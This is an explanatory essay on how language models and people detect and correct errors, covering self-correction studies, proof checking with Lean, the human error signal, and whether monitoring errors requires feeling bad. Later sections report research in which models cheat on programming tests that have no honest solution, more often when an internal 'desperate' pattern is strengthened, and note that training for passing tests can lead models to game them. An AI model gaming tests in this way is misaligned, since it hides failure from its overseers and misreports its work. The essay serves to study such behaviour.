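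The method made errors easier to locate. Models went back far enough to remove the first error in roughly 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when they wrote their reasoning as continuous text. Removing the first error made a successful repair two to four times as likely. Three stronger models labeled where the errors were, but all three agreed only about half the time, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

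The models again had most trouble detecting errors. When they had to decide for themselves whether an answer was wrong, they flagged 68% of the wrong answers but also 33% of the right ones. They changed 10.9% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Samanta and colleagues added a rule that restored the original answer if the model could not find the error it had reported or ran out of attempts. With this rule, the models corrected more answers than they made wrong.

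### Whether stronger models' errors are harder to fix

Li gave three models 500 fairly complex school mathematics problems and asked them to correct their errors. The strongest, DeepSeek-Chat, solved 94% of the problems but fixed only 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Li suggests that stronger models avoid simple arithmetic slips, so the errors they still make tend to be misunderstandings of the problem, which are harder to fix.

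This is plausible, but 30 errors are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two results. All three models are also several generations old. Stav and colleagues tested newer models, with mixed results. On open-ended reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, repaired about 9% of its errors, while the others repaired 14% to 24%. But on the multiple-choice version it repaired 25%, near the top of the others' range, and on the logic puzzles it repaired all of its errors.

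Li also found that models that detected more of their errors did not necessarily fix more of them. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku 10%, yet they fixed similar shares. However, the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% on detection.

### When something else does the checking

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, names reliable outside feedback as one of the conditions under which self-correction works. The proof checker Lean provides such feedback. A person or a model writes a mathematical proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the rules. If a step does not, Lean rejects the proof and reports where the problem is.

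Lean thus takes over detection and much of the work of locating the error, and leaves repair to the model. The model can stop as soon as Lean accepts a proof, so it cannot spoil a correct one by doubting it. Even a model that is poor at repair can then succeed by persisting. If each attempt has an independent chance r of being right, the chance of success within n attempts is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 10% and 20 attempts, this is about 88%. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so if someone translates a problem wrongly, it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

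Perfect feedback also helps only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met strict requirements, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed everything that was still wrong, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 99.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5 99.0%, while the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, succeeded 17.4% of the time. Size explained only part of the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other models of roughly similar size that started from the same drafts.

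In 85% of the failures on exact length, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. Its attempts were therefore far from independent, and the formula above would overestimate their chance of success. The strongest current models can almost always use exact feedback to meet simple requirements. But repairing a long proof is much harder than adding six words to a paragraph, so these results don't show how well the same models would use Lean's feedback.

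### Comparison with human error monitoring

As in people, a signal about an error is present in Gemma before anyone asks whether it made one. But people in a flanker task know which key is right and press the wrong one in haste, which is why Rabbitt's participants could correct every mistake. Gemma's errors were mostly gaps or mistakes in what it had learned, more like wrong guesses in a quiz. Comparing activity at the line break with the ERN is therefore only an analogy. Gemma also makes no movement, and the ERN's timing relative to a movement is central to every theory of it.

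Confidence is a closer match, because the activity at the line break tracks how strongly the model will accept or reject its answer, much as the error positivity seems to track the evidence for an error. In the brightness experiment by Steinhauser and Yeung, people's average rates of reporting errors give a d′ of about 1.5 under the strict rules and 1.7 under the lenient ones, close to Gemma's 1.67. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but the human results show how much the threshold matters. People reported about twice as many of their errors under the lenient rules, with nearly the same sensitivity. Gemma might catch far more than a third of its errors if it required less evidence before rejecting an answer, but it would also reject more correct answers.

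Both people and Gemma can correct errors without reporting them. People in the antisaccade task corrected nearly all the wrong eye movements they failed to report, and Gemma corrected some answers it had just accepted. The causes are probably different, since people already intended the right movement, while Gemma received a second request that left room for reasoning. A reasoning model that changes its approach partway through its first solution is a better parallel to Rabbitt's fast corrections, because nobody has to prompt the change.

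The likeness is weakest for adjustments after an error, such as slowing down or learning what to avoid. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so an error in one conversation changes nothing in the next unless developers later train on it. Within a conversation, the model can still process its earlier attempts, but this doesn't always help. When Jiang and colleagues removed the earlier attempts from conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B was stuck, the model was 42 percentage points more likely to produce something new on its next try, though its final success rate rose by only 11 points. Reasoning models also don't reliably check more when they are more likely to be wrong. Kang and colleagues found that they re-examined their answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

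## Whether monitoring errors well requires that they feel bad

Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong answers, and nobody has shown that it minded any of them. How much this tells us about whether errors have to feel bad depends on what "have to" means. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Feeling is part of monitoring.** A system that feels nothing about its errors isn't really monitoring them, whatever else it does.
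- **Human monitoring depends on feeling.** The two are separate, but the human brain needs the feeling in order to monitor errors well.
- **Any capable agent needs feeling.** Anything that monitors errors well, whether it is an animal or a machine, must feel bad about them.

A person who caught errors well without feeling bad about them would be evidence against all three claims, but a machine that did so wouldn't settle whether human monitoring depends on feeling.

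### Control as an emotional process

Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh (2015), in *Emotional foundations of cognitive control*, come close to saying that feeling is part of monitoring. They call negative affect an "integral, instantiating aspect" of cognitive control, which lets people override a habit or impulse in favour of a goal. In an emotional episode, an event changes a person's facial expression, bodily arousal, appraisal of the situation and subjective experience, and these changes push the person to act. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that control has the same structure, in that when two responses conflict, the person feels a brief twinge, frowns and refocuses on the task.

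The twinge might be only a by-product of monitoring. Inzlicht and colleagues think it is useful, because emotion captures attention even when people are busy and prepares them to act. They cite an experiment in which some trials with conflicting responses ended in a small win. People usually handle conflict better just after they have faced it, but this improvement disappeared after a win. The conflict had not changed, so its unpleasantness seems to matter. But a win also provides information, so in a learning model it could produce a positive prediction error that cancels the signal to increase effort, even if the person felt no pleasure.

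Some of their other evidence has weakened since 2015. They relied on the misattribution experiment, which failed to replicate, and on alcohol results that have other explanations. They also predicted that acetaminophen and psychopathy might impair control by dulling negative affect, but the evidence on both has been mixed.

Anxious people pose a less serious problem for the theory. Inzlicht and colleagues describe emotion as necessary but not sufficient for control, and suggest that anxious people worry about the twinge they feel after an error instead of acting on it. That is reasonable, but it means the best test of the theory is to study people who lack the emotion, and few experiments have managed to remove it.

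A more basic difficulty is the meaning of "affect". Their glossary defines it as any psychological state that involves judging something good or bad for oneself. Monitoring almost certainly involves affect in that sense, but the definition does not mention feeling. If affect means something felt, the claim is much stronger, and sweating, frowning and startle blinks are only indirect evidence for it. The theory also doesn't establish which part of an emotional episode refocuses attention. If bodily arousal were enough, the subjective experience would not be needed.

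### Bad feelings as a sign of failing predictions

Other theories start from what a bad feeling might be for. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence through free energy, F, which measures how badly a system's expectations fit what it senses. Under simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error. Valence is then:

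valence = −dF/dt

Valence is the rate at which free energy (F) falls. Suppose an experimenter secretly swaps the two keys in a flanker task, and F rises from 2 to 5 in one second and to 9 in the next. Valence is −3 and then −4. When the person starts to work out what happened, F falls to 6 and valence is +3, although F is still three times as high as it was at the start. The definition also distinguishes emotions by whether the change in F is speeding up or slowing down, so a rise that speeds up is fear and one that slows down is unhappiness.

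In this theory, negative valence makes the system learn faster. A simple learning rule shows why this helps:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observation − old estimate)

Someone who expects to get 90% of trials right gets only 10% right after the keys change. With a learning rate α of 0.1, their estimate falls to 82%. With α = 0.5, it falls to 50%, much closer to the true 10%. In a stable task, the higher rate would let a few unlucky trials swing the estimate too far. A signal that raises α only when things are getting worse is therefore useful.

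Pleasant surprises are hard to fit to this definition, because an unexpected win also violates expectations, so F should rise and the win should feel bad at first. Joffily and Coricelli can reply that a system has expectations at several levels, and one event can be positive at one level and negative at another.

The theory also gives little reason to think that valence must be felt. Joffily and Coricelli illustrate it with two simulated agents, one that uses its valence to regulate how it learns and another that ignores valence and directly estimates how quickly its world is changing. Valence is therefore only one way to regulate learning. A few lines of code can also compute the formula for valence, so if the formula were all there is to a bad feeling, a very simple program would have bad feelings.

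People's feelings may carry information that a reward signal lacks. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) describes research in which the gap between the emotion people expected and the one they felt predicted their later decisions, even after accounting for reward prediction errors. This suggests that human decisions depend partly on feeling, but it doesn't show that people need feelings to catch their own mistakes.

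Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, proposes that animals like us feel rising uncertainty about a biological need as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. On this theory, feeling is for situations that neither evolution nor habit has prepared the animal for, in which it has to choose between needs such as thirst and safety. Solms accepts that other systems correct themselves without feeling anything, as a thermostat does and as the human body does when it regulates its blood pressure.

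This is a better argument for feeling than most of the ERN research offers, because it suggests which errors should require feeling. Pressing the wrong key is a familiar mistake with an obvious fix, so people might handle it by reflex. The wrong eye movements that people corrected within a fifth of a second without reporting them are consistent with this. Feeling should matter more when someone discovers that their whole approach is failing, which flanker tasks hardly test.

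Solms also argues that feelings arise in the upper brainstem, partly because children born without a cerebral cortex still laugh, cry and prefer some toys to others. If so, the ERN could at most contribute to a feeling, since its proposed sources are in the cortex. Solms grants that unfelt processes could conceivably do the same job as feelings, much as some animals move without legs. If he is right, people may still depend on feeling, but not every capable agent has to.

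### Having something at stake

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals an intelligent machine is pursuing. Living things have their own goal of staying alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, the regulation of conditions in the body, and feelings reflect how well this is going. Man and Damasio propose building robots with a similar process, drawing on recent work with soft materials. They expect such machines to have equivalents of feelings and to work better across a range of environments.

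Suppose one of these robots grips a broken bottle and tears its hand. The damage itself makes the grip a mistake, so the robot's designers did not have to list broken bottles in advance. A fixed list of penalties fails when something happens that the designers did not expect.

Together with Solms's theory, this makes a strong case that capable agents need feeling. An agent in an unpredictable world will make errors that nobody foresaw, and it has to judge how much each one matters compared with its other needs. Animals that probably have feelings are the clearest examples of agents that do this well.

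The argument is weakest where it moves from having something at stake to feeling it. A robot could register damage and avoid it without feeling pain, and Man and Damasio propose a design without demonstrating that it would produce feeling. Self-preservation is also a poor guide to many errors. A wrong drug dose harms the patient but not the machine that recommended it, so the machine needs some other basis for avoiding the mistake.

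### An argument from machines

The opposing case can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. To monitor errors, a system needs an estimate of the chance that it is wrong and some measure of what an error costs.
2. A system can represent both without feeling anything.
3. Some systems detect and correct their errors, although nobody has shown that they feel anything.
4. Therefore, monitoring errors does not in general require that they feel bad.

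The first premise omits the link between estimating an error and acting on it. A system could calculate that an answer has a 40% chance of being wrong and that the error would be serious, and then do nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues think emotion provides this link in people, but in a computer program the rule for when to check an answer provides it. Adding the link to the premise therefore doesn't make feeling necessary.

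The second premise is hard to deny for simple systems. A spreadsheet can hold a 4% chance of error and a cost of $50, and multiply them. Anyone who thinks that representing an error and its cost is itself a bad feeling has to say that the spreadsheet has one. Solms avoids this by adding conditions, such as competing needs and unfamiliar situations, but he thereby accepts that an estimate and a cost alone are not a feeling. It is still disputed whether a system that met these conditions could feel nothing, and there is no agreed test.

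The third premise is too weak to support the conclusion. Nobody has shown that Gemma feels anything, but it doesn't follow that Gemma feels nothing. If language models do feel bad about their errors, they are not counterexamples.

A safer example is a computer memory that stores three copies of every bit and goes by the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are:

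3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The memory detects and corrects nearly all of its errors, reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and hardly anyone would say it feels bad about them. This is good evidence that a system can detect and correct errors without feeling. It is weaker evidence about capable agents, because the memory handles only one kind of error, which its engineers foresaw.

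### Whether machines monitor errors well enough

People who think that monitoring errors well requires feeling can accept that machines monitor some errors but deny that they do it well. Gemma, for example, missed most of its errors.

But most of those errors came from gaps or mistakes in its knowledge, and people often miss such errors too. Newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon are also fairly good at abstaining when they are likely to be wrong.

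Supporting the objection would require evidence that machines' remaining weaknesses come from a lack of feeling. The remedies that have worked so far are outside checks, clearer reasoning steps and rewards for improving an answer. Rewards give errors a lower value than right answers, but none of these methods was meant to make errors unpleasant.

The objection is more plausible for long, open-ended work, in which a person's unease might lead them to abandon a bad plan. Reasoning models re-examine their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is the opposite of what well-placed unease would produce. But a better estimate of difficulty might fix this too. An experiment could test whether a signal like Joffily and Coricelli's valence helps by giving two agents the same information about their errors, adding the signal to only one, and comparing how quickly they abandon failing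 plans. Even if the signal helped, the agent might not have to feel it.

### Whether a cost set by designers amounts to caring

Another objection is that a machine avoids errors only because its designers gave it a number to minimise. The number matters to the designers but not to the machine, so the machine doesn't care whether it is wrong.

A monitor can work well without caring about errors. A pharmacist who checks every dose because the rules require it can catch as many errors as one who lies awake worrying about patients. People also did not choose many of the penalties for their errors. Evolution made injury matter to them, and in the laboratory an experimenter decides that a false report loses ten points.

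Caring might help the worried pharmacist notice a danger that no rule mentions. A language model can notice some of these dangers without its designers listing every one, because it has learned from human writing which mistakes tend to do the most harm. But it may not act on what it has learned. If training rewards a model for passing tests, it may try to pass them even when its program is wrong. The fault then is in what the training rewarded, and a model that felt terrible about failing tests might cheat even more.

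### Emotion-like states in language models

Some models have internal states that resemble negative emotions and affect how they respond to failure. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models various tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown. When the conversation lasted eight turns, Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5 in over 70% of cases. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%.

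Kumaran and colleagues used this model to study error detection. So a model that monitors its errors without any known feeling is also one of the models most likely to act distressed when someone says it is wrong.

Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer a calm response to a frustrated one. High-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and signs of negative emotion in the model's internal activity fell too. Its scores on mathematics and reasoning tests did not get worse, so Gemma did not need to act distressed to solve problems. But these tests measure how many answers are right, not how many errors the model catches. Researchers could repeat the trivia experiment with the calmer Gemma. If distress helped the original model detect errors, the calmer one should miss more of them.

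In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed such states directly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion from the others. They then gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. In one example, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as attempts failed, and weakened once the model found a trick that passed the tests.

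To see whether the pattern affected behaviour, they strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on seven such tasks. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they weakened the pattern and about 70% when they strengthened it. The "calm" pattern had the opposite effect, and cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as they strengthened it. If desperation is this model's version of feeling bad about failure, it made error handling worse, because the model more often hid the failure instead of reporting that the task was impossible. However, the tasks had no honest solution, so the experiment can't show whether a little desperation helps a model correct an error when a fix exists.

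Other observations suggest that feeling bad might sometimes help. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes a case where the desperate pattern became active after Claude had used much of its computing budget, and Claude decided to work more efficiently. Sofroniew and colleagues also found a "panicked" pattern when the model counted 21 customers in a document that gave the total as 20, and an "unsettled" one when it repeatedly checked its answers. These patterns might help the model check its work or only reflect the anxious tone of what it was writing. Researchers could find out by weakening the patterns and counting how many errors the model still catches.

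A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows something that looks more like a reaction to the error itself. *Answer Thrashing*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's report on the model, describes rare episodes in which the model detects something wrong with its answer but can't immediately fix it. According to the summary, patterns for negative emotions rose when the model first gave the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. This result is an average over 40 episodes, and it doesn't show whether the patterns helped or hindered the model's recovery.

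None of this shows that the models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does, and the patterns they found also become active when the model processes other people's emotions. Goldenberg and Gross argue that these patterns represent emotion concepts and are not emotions (*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, 2026). Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and changes what the person is motivated to do, and Goldenberg and Gross see no such reorganisation in Claude.

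Goldenberg and Gross are right that representing desperation is not the same as being desperate, but the evidence doesn't establish their claim that nothing like narrowed attention occurs. A language model's current internal activity partly determines which earlier text it draws on, so the desperation pattern could change what the model attends to, and researchers could measure this. Goldenberg and Gross also object that Claude's patterns are too consistent, because human emotions vary from one occasion to the next. But Chang and colleagues found a pattern of brain activity that reliably tracked negative emotion in new people, so some consistency is compatible with real emotion.

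If these states are feelings, Claude and Gemma would no longer be examples of monitoring without feeling. The computer memory would still be one, and it would still be unclear whether the feelings help.

### If phenomenal feeling is an illusion

Philosophers call the felt quality of an experience, such as the sting of a mistake, phenomenal. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), the philosopher Keith Frankish argues that experiences only seem to have such qualities. On his account, when a mistake stings, the person's attention shifts, their body reacts and they want to undo the error. These reactions are real, but introspection, the person's awareness of their own mental states, misrepresents them as a simple, private quality of badness. Frankish accepts that mistakes bother people but denies that being bothered involves a phenomenal quality beyond the reactions and the way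 people represent them.

One objection to illusionism is that if something seems to hurt, it does hurt, so the pain can't be an illusion. Illusionists reply that this assumes its conclusion if "seeming to hurt" already involves a phenomenal quality. They explain the seeming as the brain representing its own state in a certain way, along with the judgments that follow. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, and it is incompatible with Solms's theory, in which real feelings have a function.

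If Frankish is right, error monitoring can't require phenomenal feeling, because people monitor their errors without having any. The remaining question is whether a monitor has to represent its own state as bad ("I am doing badly"). This is different from representing an answer as wrong ("Sydney is the wrong answer") or an error as expensive ("this mistake will cost $50"), because neither of those is about the monitor's own state.

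People can correct a single slip without considering how well they are doing, but over a longer period it helps to know. A proofreader who notices they are missing more typos than usual can take a break, and a model that detects five failed attempts in a row can request help. Joffily and Coricelli's valence is a signal of this kind, because it tracks whether the agent's own predictions are getting worse. A flexible monitor therefore probably needs to represent its own performance as poor when it is.

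A log can record five failures in a row without representing them as awful. People's sense that their failures are awful may make poor performance harder to ignore, or it may make them give up, as the distressed students seemed to do in the experiment by Luu and colleagues. No experiment has separated this sense from the information that things are going badly.

It is also hard to tell whether a model represents its own state as bad. Gemma's complaints are weak evidence, because it learned from human writing how frustrated people express themselves. A better test would be to change a model's internal state directly and see whether its description of itself changes to match. In one of the programming tasks, strengthening the desperate pattern made Claude cheat every time, yet its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. A state that works somewhat like distress can therefore change how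 a model handles failure without appearing in what the model writes.
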